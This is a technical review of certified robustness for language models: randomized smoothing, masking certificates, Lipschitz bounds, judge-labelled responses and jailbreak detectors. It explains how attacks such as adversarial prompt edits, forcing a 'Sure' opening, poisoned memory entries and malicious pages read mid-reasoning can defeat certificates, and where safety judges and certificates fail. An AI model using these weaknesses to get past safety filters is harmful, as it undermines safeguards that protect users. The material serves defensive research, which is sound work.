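Voting also undoes the smoothing when the answer is a single token. Suppose the request detector gives "harmful" a score of 3 and "harmless" a score of 1. "Harmful" has a probability of 88% at temperature 1 and 62% at temperature 4, so it wins a large enough vote at either temperature. If an attack swaps the two scores, "harmless" wins at both temperatures instead. Raising the temperature only makes it harder to identify the winner from a limited number of runs.

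For a reasoning trace, the limits for individual tokens add up. Suppose that after any shared beginning, the two prompts' next-token probabilities differ by at most $s$. One can then imagine coordinating the random draws so that the two traces choose the same token with probability at least $1-s$ at each step. Over $n$ tokens they stay identical with probability at least $(1-s)^n$, and identical traces give identical answers, so

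$$t \le 1 - (1-s)^n.$$

With 1,000 tokens, an $s$ of 0.001 allows a $t$ of 0.63. To keep $t$ below 0.2, $s$ must be below 0.00022, so no score may move by more than about 0.00045 at temperature 1. This limit is often stricter than necessary because different traces can end in the same answer, but that must be proved before a certificate can rely on it.

A higher temperature can also directly make harmful responses more likely. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled the same model on the same prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

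### Noise that arrives before the model reads the prompt

Input noise does give a value of $t$, because it is applied before the network can amplify the change in the prompt. This $t$ is the total variation distance between the noisy versions of the two prompts, which depends only on the noise. The model cannot increase this distance, however long it reasons, because identical noisy prompts lead to the same distribution of answers. With masking, $t$ is the $1-\beta^d$ in the masking certificate.

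*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes Gaussian noise as a way to make any model smooth. The resulting limit on sensitivity depends only on the strength of the noise, so it would hold for the brittle model too.

### Smoothness across reasoning steps

A defender could avoid the noise if the model itself were provably smooth. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $r$ never moves its output by more than $Lr$. If a classifier's scores have this property, no change smaller than

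$$\frac{\text{top score} - \text{second score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter its decision, where both distances are ordinary straight-line ones. With a gap of 2 between the scores, the certified radius is 1.41 if $L = 1$ and 0.014 if $L = 100$. As Brau and colleagues emphasise, this certificate takes a single run of the model, provided that somebody knows $L$.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, extend the idea to multistep reasoning. They represent the whole prompt as a vector $x$ and the state of the reasoning after $k$ steps as another vector $h_k$. Each step combines the previous state with the prompt:

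$$h_1 = f(0, x), \qquad h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x).$$

They assume that constants $\gamma$ and $C$ exist such that

$$\|f(h,x) - f(h',x')\| \le \gamma\|h - h'\| + C\|x - x'\|.$$

Here $\gamma$ limits how much of an existing disturbance passes from one step to the next, and $C$ limits how much the altered prompt adds at each step. If the prompt moves by $\delta$ and $\varepsilon_k$ is the resulting change in the state after step $k$, then $\|\varepsilon_k\| \le \gamma\|\varepsilon_{k-1}\| + C\|\delta\|$. Applying this repeatedly gives their Theorem 1. For $\gamma < 1$ and $K$ steps,

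$$\|\varepsilon_K\| \le \left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\big(1-\gamma^K\big)\right)\|\delta\|,$$

where $A$ is the largest ratio of the first step's disturbance to the change in the prompt. The first term fades as the reasoning continues. The second grows towards $C/(1-\gamma)$, because the model goes on reading the altered prompt at every step. If the final answer can tolerate a disturbance of size $R$, then even unlimited reasoning guarantees protection only against prompt changes of size

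$$\|\delta\| \le \frac{R(1-\gamma)}{C}.$$

When $\gamma = 0.5$, $C = 1$, $R = 1$ and $A = 6$, the multiplier on $\|\delta\|$ is 4 after one step, 3 after two and 2.5 after three, and it approaches 2 with more steps. The guaranteed tolerance therefore rises from 0.25 towards 0.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a changed prompt but cannot remove it.

The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's model. Both traces start from the same zero state, so the first step's disturbance is at most $C\|\delta\|$ and $A$ cannot exceed $C$. With $A = 1$ in the example, the multiplier is 1.5 after one step and 1.75 after two, and it rises towards 2. The guaranteed tolerance therefore falls from 0.67 towards 0.5 as the reasoning gets longer. The multiplier could fall with length only if $A$ were larger than $C/(1-\gamma)$, which the shared starting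 state rules out.

The second half also needs care, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the disturbance. A model that ignored its prompt would have no disturbance, yet it would satisfy the assumption with $C = 1$, and the formula would still allow a nonzero disturbance. The theorem shows how much protection this method can guarantee, but not whether a disturbance actually persists.

### What the experiments measured

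Wang and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science questions. For each model and question set, they collected 11 to 29 prompts from automatic tools that search for better instructions. The model answered each question once per prompt at temperature 0. They then measured how much its answers to each question varied, on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 1 (all differ).

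On mathematics, this fluctuation ranged from 0.475 for Llama-2-7B to 0.097 for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3 figure is close to what would result if just one of its 13 prompts led to a different answer. Across all the questions, fluctuation correlated with the difference between prompt vectors at 0.619, but answers often varied a lot even when the vectors were close together.

To study the effect of reasoning length, the researchers told the models to reason in an exact number of steps, from 1 to 16, and counted the steps they actually took. Fluctuation fell as the number of steps rose, then levelled off. This is evidence that longer reasoning can make answers more consistent across reworded instructions, and it agrees with some of the attack tests on reasoning length. But the researchers did not search for harmful wordings, so the results describe typical changes rather than the worst one. The experiment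 also did not test repeated sampling, because the model answered each prompt only once, at temperature 0.

### Why fitted constants cannot certify a model

Wang and colleagues also estimated $\gamma$, by treating the inequality in Theorem 1 as an equality and finding the value that best fitted their data:

| Question set | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
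| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.662 | 0.476 | 0.879 | 0.754 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.892 | 0.218 | 0.896 | 0.744 |
| Science (GPQA) | 0.671 | 0.014 | 0.871 | 0.015 |

Every fitted value of $\gamma$ is below 1, which they take as support for their assumption. But a certificate needs an upper bound that holds for every pair of inputs, and a least-squares fit only gives a typical value. The fits also disagree for a single model. With the same $R$ and $C$, using Qwen3-8B's science value as the limit would give a guaranteed tolerance four times as large as using its mathematics value. An attacker can also search for inputs where the true $\gamma$ is higher than either.

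Underestimating sensitivity is dangerous because it makes the certified radius, which is calculated by dividing by sensitivity, too large. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable errors in the reference software for one certification method for images. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of test images at a distance within which attacks could still change the model's predictions.

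Small perturbations can also change written reasoning abruptly. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) prove in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* that if the model always picks the top-scoring token, internal noise too small to change that choice has no effect on the written trace, because each written token discards the noise. Once the noise changes one choice, the model continues from different text and this protection ends. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly perturbed the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens and found that the resulting runs moved apart in intermittent jumps. A Lipschitz bound requires the final difference to be at most a fixed multiple of the original perturbation, and a jump near a tie between two tokens violates this for every finite multiple. Sampling at a positive temperature removes this obstacle because the token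 probabilities then change gradually with the scores, but the defender still has to prove how far the scores can move.

A certified radius in the vector space may also fail to cover any change to the text. Each token has a fixed vector, called its embedding, so replacing a token moves the input by at least the distance to the nearest other token's embedding. If the certified radius is smaller than that distance, the certificate covers no attack that someone could type. Brau and colleagues cite work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that avoids this problem by bounding a language classifier's sensitivity per token edit.

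### What would settle the question

Full-size reasoning models still lack a value of $t$ that someone can calculate and verify. This value would have to cover every allowed change of tokens, include the effect of the change on the whole sampled trace, and be less than half the vote margin. The calculation would also have to allow for rounding errors. An attack could instead rule out such a value for a particular model. If one allowed prompt moves the answer distribution by 0.5, no $t$ below 0.5 is valid for that model.

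Standard attention makes such a calculation difficult because its sensitivity grows without limit as its inputs grow. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that the components of a standard model have finite Lipschitz constants on a bounded set of inputs, but multiplying the constants of many layers tends to give an enormous number.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the Lipschitz bound small by modifying attention and restricting the network's weights throughout training. On a small image classifier, they lowered the bound from about 7,619 to 15.2 without losing accuracy, and the model withstood larger attacks. They then trained language models with 145 million parameters, far smaller than current reasoning models. A model with a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2%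 of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to $10^{264}$.

Even a bound of 10 would be too large for the certificate described above. Two unrelated token embeddings of the maximum length that Newhouse and colleagues allow are about 1.4 apart on their scale. Replacing one with the other could therefore move the scores by 14, even if we generously assume that the bound applies to each score separately. At temperature 1, the limit on the change in next-token probabilities would then be above 99.999%, which guarantees almost nothing.

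The true sensitivity may be far lower than these bounds. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that their bound is loose. The largest internal value they saw in the $10^{264}$ model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. One way forward is to calculate tighter bounds for parts of a model. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies local sensitivity bounds for selected layers of TinyLlama, a small open language model, but it has to assume that real models as a whole are smooth. Brau and colleagues wrote in an October 2026 survey that they knew of no transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

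## Can a certificate cover a sampled reasoning trace and a free-form answer?

Adding noise to the input limits the effect of a changed prompt, even when nobody knows how sensitive the model is. But most text certificates computed so far are for detectors that answer in one word. A reasoning model may write thousands of sampled tokens before it answers, and the answer may be a page of prose. The sampled tokens cause no mathematical difficulty, but the prose is harder to handle because a certificate needs a label or a score. Some rule must first reduce each response to one of these.

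### Why random traces do not break the certificate

Suppose the request detector reasons before it gives a verdict. On one noisy text $z$ it may flag the request on some runs and pass it on others. Averaging over all the random draws in the trace gives a single score,

$$\bar f(z) = \Pr[\text{a trace on } z \text{ ends in "harmful"}].$$

This score lies between 0 and 1, which is the only property of the base function that the knapsack argument uses. A detector that flags $z$ on half of its runs is treated as giving $z$ a score of 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the length of the trace.

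The data-processing inequality leads to the same conclusion. If two random inputs pass through the same later step, random or not, the results cannot be easier to tell apart than the inputs were. Everything the model does with a noisy prompt is such a step. Chen and colleagues use this reasoning in their proofs, where they replace a random later step with its average. Their main experiments also include a random later step, in which a model repairs the noisy text.

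One fresh trace per noisy copy is enough. Each verdict is then an independent draw that comes out "harmful" with probability $p_A$, so the usual confidence bounds apply. Running $r$ traces on each of $m$ copies gives an estimate with variance

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\operatorname{Var}_z[\bar f(z)] + \frac{\operatorname{E}_z[\bar f(z)(1-\bar f(z))]}{r}\right).$$

For a fixed total of $mr$ traces, the standard error of the estimate of $p_A$ is smallest when $r = 1$. If half of the noisy copies have a score of 1 and the other half 0.8, then 1,000 traces on separate copies give a standard error of 0.009, while ten traces on each of 100 copies give 0.013. A defender who treated the verdicts from those 100 copies as 1,000 independent samples would overstate their confidence in the estimate.

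Extra traces can still help if the defender votes over the traces within each noisy copy, because this changes the base function. Suppose each trace is right with probability 0.8 on every noisy copy. With 75% of tokens masked, a single trace per copy supports a majority certificate for one changed token. A vote over 15 traces raises $p_A$ to 0.996, which extends the certificate to two tokens. Self-consistency can therefore enlarge a certificate if most traces are right on most noisy copies, though here it takes 15 times as much compute.

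### The tighter bound needs fixed seeds

Random traces do rule out the stronger bound that holds for base functions that always score 0 or 1. In the earlier knapsack example, the three noisy texts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the original prompt and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under the attacked one. With $p_A = 0.7$, the ordinary bound guarantees an average of 0.3 under attack. Among detectors that score every text 0 or 1 and average at least 0.7 under the original prompt, the one that flags only the first two texts has the lowest average under attack, 0.4.

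But a reasoning detector might always flag the first text, flag the second on two thirds of runs and never flag the third. Its average is exactly 0.7 on the original prompt and 0.3 on the attacked one, so a guarantee of 0.4 would be false. To use the stronger bound, the defender has to fix the random seed for each noisy text, so that the same text always produces the same trace and verdict. The certificate then applies to that seeded detector, and the deployed system must use the same seeds.

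Giving up the stronger bound usually weakens the guarantee only slightly. The two bounds differ by at most the probability of a single noisy text under the attacked prompt, because the weaker bound counts at most one text fractionally, and counting that text in full is enough to reach the required total. If the noise masks each of 20 tokens with probability one half, each pattern of masks has a probability of about one in a million.

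### What the model may read

The argument holds only if the attacker's text reaches the model through the noise and by no other route. That requires three things of the system:

- The reasoning model must see the noisy prompt and never the original. It may also read text that the attacker cannot change, such as the operator's instructions, which Cheng and colleagues assume to be fixed.
- The random draws must not depend on the attacker's text except through the noisy prompt. A seed computed from the noisy prompt is safe. One computed from the original prompt is not, because two prompts could then lead to different traces even when the noise had made them identical.
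- No text controlled by the attacker may enter while the model is reasoning. If the model searches the web halfway through a trace and opens a malicious page, the attacker can change the answer without touching the prompt.

The last requirement excludes many current agents, unless the defender also adds noise to the other sources. *SMSR* (2026) applies the hiding argument to agents that store text from one session and retrieve it in later ones, with a limit on how many retrieved entries the attacker controls. A defender could combine such a defence with a noisy prompt. If independent noise hides all the changed tokens with probability 0.9 and all the poisoned entries with probability 0.8, it hides both with probability 0.72, so the attack can lower $p_A$ by at most 0.28.

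Conversations raise a similar problem because the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, and earlier messages remain in the model's input. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) describes existing jailbreak certificates, including erase-and-check and the knapsack method, as limited to a single turn.

### Three ways to certify free-form output

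Chen and colleagues set out three options. The first is to certify a detector that reads the prompt, as they do in their experiments. This avoids having to certify free-form output, but the certificate doesn't cover what the model writes after the detector lets a request through.

The second is to certify the first word. Many automated attacks try to make the model begin its reply with "Sure", so proving that it never does would stop them. Chen and colleagues require the probability that the first word is not "Sure" to stay above $1 - 1/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. "Sure" then has a probability below $1/|V|$ and cannot be the most probable word, since at least one word must have a probability of $1/|V|$ or more. This requirement is extremely strict, because masking can never guarantee more than $\beta^d$ after $d$ changed tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257, the defender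 would have to mask more than 99.998% of the prompt. An attacker could also aim for a different opening.

The third option is to let a judge read the whole response and label it 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not. The judge and the model together form one base function, and the certificate covers the average label. This is the most general option because a judge can check code, mathematics or a chain of thought as well as safety. But Chen and colleagues warn that useful certificates may be hard to obtain. Applied to responses, their detector's threshold of 0.0046% would guarantee only that the model behaves safely at least 0.0046% of the time. To guarantee a safe response with 95% probability after one changed token, the defender would have to mask at least 95% of the prompt, even with a perfect score on the clean prompt. Taking a majority vote over the labels reduces the share that must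 be masked to just over half.

### Judged responses from vision-language models

The most developed test of the judge approach adds noise to images instead of text. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues studied models that read a picture and a written request. The attacker alters the picture to make the model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The defence runs the model on many copies of the picture, each with different Gaussian noise, and leaves the request unchanged. A second language model labels each response "harmful" or "harmless", and the standard image certificate then applies to the majority label.

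Judges make mistakes, so the observed share of "harmless" labels may differ from the true share. Suppose a judge mislabels a fraction $\varepsilon$ of responses in each direction. If $p$ is the true share and $q$ the observed one, then $q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$, which gives

$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With a lower confidence bound of 0.90 on $q$ and an error rate of 5%, the true share is at least 0.944. Seferis and colleagues also prove that when $q$ is above one half and $\varepsilon$ is unknown but below one half, the uncorrected bound on $q$ is still valid for $p$. Symmetric mistakes move the observed share towards one half, so ignoring them can only make the radius smaller.

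This convenient result depends on the symmetry. A judge that never objects to a harmless response but passes 20% of harmful ones would turn a true harmless share of 0.45 into an observed 0.56. The system would then certify "harmless" although most responses were harmful. A safer correction uses only the rate $\phi$ at which the judge passes harmful responses:

$$p \ge \frac{q-\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

With an observed bound of 0.90 and a $\phi$ of 0.2, the true share is at least 0.875. The defender has to measure $\phi$ on hand-labelled responses to noisy copies of the unattacked input. The smoothing theorem then extends the bound on the true share from that input to attacked inputs, without further assumptions about the judge.

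Seferis and colleagues also describe mapping a robot's replies to a short list of commands, such as "move forward" or "open gripper", which then serve as labels. For open questions, they describe using a judge to compare each new answer with the earlier ones and group those that mean the same, so that "18 dollars" and "she makes $18 a day" count as one answer. The groups then depend on which answers come first, so the votes are not strictly independent. A defender could avoid this by taking a reference answer from a pilot sample and asking the judge only whether each new answer matches it.

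The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Google's Gemma 2 as the judge. They measured how the radius grows with the number of noisy copies. For inputs where $p_A$ is mostly above 0.7, Seferis and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\frac{\text{average radius with } n \text{ samples}}{\text{average radius with unlimited samples}} \approx 1 - \frac{1.64\,z_\alpha}{\sqrt n},$$

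where $z_\alpha$ is 3.29 at the error rate of 0.1% that they used. The formula gives 46% for 100 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. In the tests, 100 samples produced about half of the radius that 10,000 did, as predicted. Using 80 to 100 samples instead of 10,000 lowered certified accuracy by about 15%. Certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000 on four graphics processors, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary response.

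For at least one harmful request, the model complied with most noisy copies even without an attack, so there was no refusal to certify. The certificates also assume that the attacker does not change the written request. Seferis and colleagues say that finding a suitable noise distribution for text prompts is an open problem.

### Decisions by groups of agents

Smoothing can also apply to messages between agents, if the messages are numbers. In *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), each agent holds a position between 0 and 1 and tries to agree on a common position with its neighbours. Before an agent moves, the system adds Gaussian noise to all the positions that agent has received and samples several decisions from the agent's language model. If the first few decisions vary widely, the system takes more samples.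 It then drops the most extreme decisions and averages the rest.

The theorem divides the possible decisions into regions and applies the image certificate to the most likely region. With noise of strength 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the top two regions, the radius is 0.128. One malicious neighbour could misreport its position by up to this radius without changing the most likely region, or four could misreport theirs by 0.064 each. But the system acts on a trimmed average of the decisions, and the theorem doesn't show that this average stays in the certified region.

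Stable individual decisions also don't guarantee that a group will agree. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that language-model agents can fail to reach agreement even where classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists. Filters from that theory, which discard suspicious values, improved the results.

### The vote, the reply and the trace

The certificate covers a vote over many runs, but a chatbot user receives a single reply. Suppose a certificate guarantees that at least 55% of noisy runs give a harmless response under attack. A vote over 1,000 runs will then come out "harmless" about 99.9% of the time. If the system then runs the model once more on a fresh noisy copy of the prompt and shows the result, the user could still receive a harmful reply up to 45% of the time. In the Disrupt-and-Rectify defence, the reply is even less closely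 tied to the vote, because the model answers the user's original prompt without added noise.

SmoothLLM instead returns one of the responses whose verdict matches the majority, so the reply has at least passed the judge. This is safer, but in the example, a judge that passes 10% of harmful responses would still let one through in up to 8% of replies.

Operators may have good reasons to deploy an uncertified system. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports certificates for agents that plan routes, but smoothing lowered the agents' success rate to about 65% when they were not under attack. The paper therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed agents, which have no certificate, and treats the certificate as a "smoothness sanity check".

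A certificate for the answer does not cover the steps that led to it. One run on the duck problem might calculate $16-3-4$ as 8 and then $2 \times 8$ as 18. The mistakes cancel out, so the run still counts as a vote for the right answer. To certify the reasoning, the judge would have to read the whole trace and accept it only if every step is valid. Fewer runs would pass, so $p_A$ and the radius would be smaller.

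### Can reasoning repair a noisy prompt?

A certificate requires a high $p_A$ on prompts with many missing words, and a model that reasons well might work out what is missing. Researchers first tried repairing corrupted inputs with images, by placing a noise-removing model in front of an ordinary classifier. RanMASK, a 2021 method for text, masked words without repairing them. In 2024, Ji and colleagues introduced SelfDenoise, in which the language model itself fills in the masked words before classifying the text. The repair step uses only the masked text, so it satisfies the conditions above.

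In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with a new one, also called CluCERT. It first asks a language model for the most important words in a text and drops the rest. It then replaces random words with synonyms from a dictionary, groups the resulting sentences by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group. The table gives their reported average radii, in words, for ChatGPT-3.5 with 1,000 noisy copies per text. All three methods used the same shortened texts.

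| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

SelfDenoise improves on plain masking by 11% to 15%, which suggests that repair helps somewhat. CluCERT is also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, because looking up synonyms takes no model calls. In separate tests on film reviews with the open model Vicuna, one attack succeeded 41.3% of the time against CluCERT, compared with 52.3% against RanMASK and 44.6% against SelfDenoise.

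CluCERT's radii are not valid certificates as they stand. The proof assumes that hiding a changed word makes the original and attacked texts identical. But the replacement is a synonym looked up in a dictionary using the hidden word, so it reveals something about that word. Grouping adds another problem, because only the largest group's votes count. If two groups contain 51% and 49% of the sentences, an attack that moves 2% of them can make the other group the largest and replace every counted vote. The radius also applies to the shortened text, and changing one word in the full text could alter which words the model keeps.

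When there are many possible answers, the formula can also certify an answer that an attack could change. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that at least one changed word stays visible. CluCERT certifies the leading answer if its margin exceeds $2\gamma\Delta$, and Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to approximately $p_A$ by assuming that the model's answer is independent of which words are visible. Suppose $p_A = 0.4$, every rival has a probability of at most 0.05, and $\Delta = 0.4$. The margin of 0.35 exceeds the required 0.32, so CluCERT certifies the answer. But an attack could make every run with a visible changed word give the same rival answer. Even under the independence assumption, the leading answer's probability would then fall to 0.24 and the rival's would rise to 0.43.

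The GSM8K test doesn't measure the effect of reasoning either, because its prompt asked for only the final number. Reasoning could hardly have helped a masking certificate on arithmetic anyway. The duck problem contains four numbers, and the model can't work out how many eggs the ducks lay if the noise hides the 16. A majority certificate requires masking more than half of the tokens, so the chance that all four numbers stay visible is below $0.5^4 = 0.0625$. Apart from lucky guesses, $p_A$ is also below 0.0625, however long the model reasons.

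Harmful requests are easier to recover after some words are changed because their words often overlap in meaning. When GPT-4o repaired masked requests for Chen and colleagues' detector, the average certificate covered more changed tokens than Chen and colleagues estimate a request can lose before its harmful meaning disappears. GPT-4o could apparently reconstruct a harmful request from context even when the key words were gone. It did worse with random replacements, which don't show where a word has changed. The average radius was then 1.42, slightly below the 1.54 of a smaller model built for the task, because GPT-4o changed too many words and often replaced harmful words with harmless ones.

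It is unknown whether a long reasoning trace would do better than a single repair step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought prompting can improve robustness but that models using it remain somewhat vulnerable to subtle input noise. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models usually recover from damaged traces, but in those tests the problem itself was intact.

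### An experiment that would settle the matter

A brief search for work since June 2025 found no certificate computed on a current reasoning model. Nothing in the mathematics prevents one. The request detector is the natural place to start, because it has two labels and needs no judge. Under a plain majority vote with masking, $p_A$ would have to exceed these values:

| Share of tokens masked | To certify one changed token | Two | Three |
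|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.90 | impossible | impossible |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose an open reasoning model, a set of harmful requests of varied length and a set of harmless ones. Fix the model version, masking rate and reasoning budget in advance, and switch off all tools.
2. Draw 1,000 masked copies of each request and run one fresh trace on each.
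3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ and the certified radius. With 80% masking and 740 of the 1,000 copies flagged, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of 0.701, just enough to certify one token.
4. Repeat the test on the same masked copies with reasoning switched off and at several reasoning lengths.
5. Check how often the detector flags the harmless requests, since one that flags everything would have a perfect $p_A$.

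If reasoning raises $p_A$ above 0.70 on requests where the same model stays below 0.70 without reasoning, and false alarms stay rare, then reasoning allows certificates that the model couldn't get before. If $p_A$ stays low at every reasoning length, the masked copies probably contain too little of the request, and the defender will need a different kind of noise.

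## Do the certified changes match the changes that matter in language?

Even if that experiment succeeded, it would certify robustness to a number of replaced tokens. That number is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, because replacing one token can reverse the correct answer and rewording the whole text can leave it the same. Researchers have therefore tried to certify other kinds of change, such as synonym swaps, insertions and deletions. These are closer to what attackers do, but each certificate needs an extra assumption about language.

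### The same-answer assumption

The idea of a certified radius comes from image recognition, and it carries an assumption that is easy to overlook: every input within the radius must have the same correct answer. If $O(x)$ is the label that people would give to $x$, then

$$O(x') = O(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \in B(x).$$

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a model can fail in two opposite ways. It can be too sensitive and change its answer when the correct one stays the same, or too invariant and keep its answer when the correct one changes. A certificate guarantees that the model is not too sensitive within a given radius. But where the correct answer changes within that radius, the certificate also guarantees that the model is too invariant.

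Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST. They took a model with a certified accuracy of 87% against attackers who may change each pixel by up to 40% of the full brightness range. They altered handwritten digits within that limit, trying to make people read a different digit. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images that a program had altered, and on only 12% of those the researchers had altered by hand. The certificates were still valid because the model had kept its original answer, as the proof required, even though people now saw a different digit.

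Swapping one number in the duck problem breaks the assumption, but the answer stays the same when the whole problem is reworded: "Of the 16 eggs her ducks lay each day, 3 go into breakfast and 4 into baking, and she gets 2 dollars for every egg left." Measured in tokens, this rewording is a much larger change than the swapped number. A radius small enough to exclude every edit that changes the answer would be zero, and one large enough to include the rewording would also include a huge number of different problems.

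*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines an altered text as an attack only if human annotators would still give it the original label. But the paper's masking certificate covers every replacement of up to a certain number of words, including replacements that would lead people to change the label.

### Why masking cannot certify an arithmetic answer

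Suppose the noise masks each token with probability $\beta$, and the model solves the duck problem whenever it can see that the woman eats 3 eggs. If the noise hides the 3, the model has to guess, and it reaches the correct answer with probability $g$. Then

$$p_A \le (1-\beta) + \beta g.$$

For one changed token, the masking certificate subtracts $1-\beta$ from $p_A$, so it can guarantee a score of at most $\beta g$. With $\beta = 0.6$ and $g = 0.1$, that limit is 6%, far below a majority.

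A better proof could not raise that figure. The certificate fails here because replacing the 3 with a 5 changes the correct answer from 18 to 14. A careful model answers 14 whenever it sees the 5, and answers 18 only when the noise hides the number and the model happens to guess 3, which has probability $\beta g$. The bound equals this probability, so any higher guarantee would be false for that model.

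A large certificate on such a problem would be a bad sign. Suppose a model has memorised the duck problem and fills in a 3 whenever the number is missing. Then $g$ and $p_A$ are both 1, and with $\beta = 0.6$ the guaranteed score is 0.6, which is enough to certify 18 against any single replacement. If a user then asks about a woman who eats 5 eggs, the certificate guarantees that the model will still answer 18 on most noisy copies, even though 18 is now wrong.

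Even if an operator keeps the numbers visible and certifies changes to the other words only, those changes can alter the correct answer. For example, changing "a day" to "a week" in the final question changes the answer from 18 to 126 dollars. The operator would have to identify every word that affects the answer, which requires understanding the problem.

### How many tokens a harmful request can lose

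Harmful requests are easier to certify than arithmetic because several words often reveal the same purpose. Chen and colleagues define $K(x)$ as the smallest number of tokens an attacker must strip of information to erase the harmful meaning. If two words each reveal the harmful purpose by themselves, the attacker must remove both, so $K$ is 2.

Their Human Bound is the largest radius within which a perfect judge would still call every version of the request harmful. Since $K(x)$ changes can remove the harmful meaning, this radius satisfies

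$$R_{\text{human}}(x) \le K(x) - 1.$$

The Bayesian Bound adds the effect of the noise, which hides all $K$ critical tokens with probability $\beta^K$. A detector that judges correctly cannot flag those copies, so

$$p_A \le 1 - \beta^{K(x)}.$$

Putting this highest possible $p_A$ into the certificate for random replacement gives the largest radius that the method could reach.

Chen and colleagues estimated $K$ themselves for 50 AdvBench requests, and the Human Bound averaged 2.12 tokens. GPT-4o's average certificate under random replacement is already close to this, at 2.02 tokens. When the noise and the attacker replace characters instead of tokens, the Human Bound is 4.04 characters and GPT-4o's average certificate is 3.84. Better proofs would therefore add little for such short requests.

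The estimates are rough, however, because nobody else annotated the requests. They are also doubtful because the paper's own example gives $K = 2$ for a request that needs both a harmful action and a target. If it needs both, removing either one is enough, so $K$ is 1 by the definition. If the annotations followed this example, the true bounds are lower.

For their test with repeated requests, Chen and colleagues assumed that $K$ grows in proportion to the number of copies. The table shows average radii in tokens, with $\beta = 0.25$ for the last two columns.

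| Copies of the request | Human Bound | Bayesian Bound | Certificate with random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 |

The gap between the two bounds grows from 0.02 to 6.64 tokens. Chen and colleagues say this happens because the noise removes the information the detector needs. But in their formula, $\beta^K$ shrinks as $K$ grows, so the noise becomes less likely to hide all the critical tokens.

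The masking formula, which gives similar radii, suggests a better explanation. With the highest possible $p_A$, the guaranteed score after $d$ changes is $\beta^d - \beta^K$, which must stay above the detector's threshold of 0.000046. If $K = 3$, the score after two changes is 0.047, so the certificate reaches the Human Bound. If $K = 15$, the harmful meaning survives 14 changes, but the guaranteed score falls below the threshold after eight, to 0.000015, because the noisy copies of the two prompts overlap too rarely. Heavier noise would help here, because repetition leaves enough evidence visible. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same calculation allows 13 changes.

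The Human Bound limits what a perfect judge could certify, but a real detector can exceed it. The certificates with GPT-4o's repairs did, averaging 2.76 tokens. If the annotations are right, some of these certificates cover versions that are no longer harmful, and the detector is certain to flag those versions by mistake. This may be acceptable for a safety filter.

Chen and colleagues suggest noise that treats important words differently from unimportant ones, but nobody has yet found a practical way to certify it. Such noise would depend on the prompt, so an attacker could influence it by changing the prompt.

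### Synonym lists

Certifying only changes that usually preserve meaning makes the same-answer assumption more plausible. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) assumes that the attacker replaces words with synonyms from a table that the defender knows. The attacker may replace every word in the text.

The defender's noise replaces each word with a random member of a set of up to 100 related words. For a word $w$, let $q_w$ be the smallest share of this set that $w$ has in common with any of its listed synonyms. If the attacker swaps the words in a set $S$, the probability of any label changes by at most

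$$1 - \prod_{w \in S} q_w.$$

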